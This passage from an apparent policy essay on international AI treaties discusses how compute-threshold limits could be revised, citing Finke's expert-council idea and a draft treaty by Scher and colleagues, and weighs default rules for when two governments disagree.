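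The organisation that decides when to relax the limits would have the hardest task. Finke considers giving this job to a council of experts, but notes that members might reject its judgement because they weigh unemployment against loss of control differently, or because they are more or less cautious than the experts. A and B would also disagree about who should sit on the council. Finke's design assumes that the signatories consider AI about as dangerous as governments in the 1960s considered nuclear war, and A and B share much less alarm than that. Finke explains more about how governments could stay in an agreement as their views changed than about how to bring in a doubtful government.

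The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let members change its computing thresholds once it was in force. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit to train, so the ban would have covered a system that was already public. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Members could change the thresholds because better methods produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing every year, which makes a fixed limit laxer over time. The executive council would start with only the United States and China, so few parties would have to agree to any change.

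Revisable limits need a rule for what happens when members cannot agree on a revision. If the limits lapse unless everyone renews them, B can end them by remaining unconvinced. If they stay until everyone agrees to lift them, A can keep them in place for as long as it is afraid. The default favours one government's forecast over the other's, so A and B would bargain hard over it. They might compromise by letting light obligations, such as monitoring and sharing test results, continue automatically, while more burdensome limits lapse unless both governments renew them.
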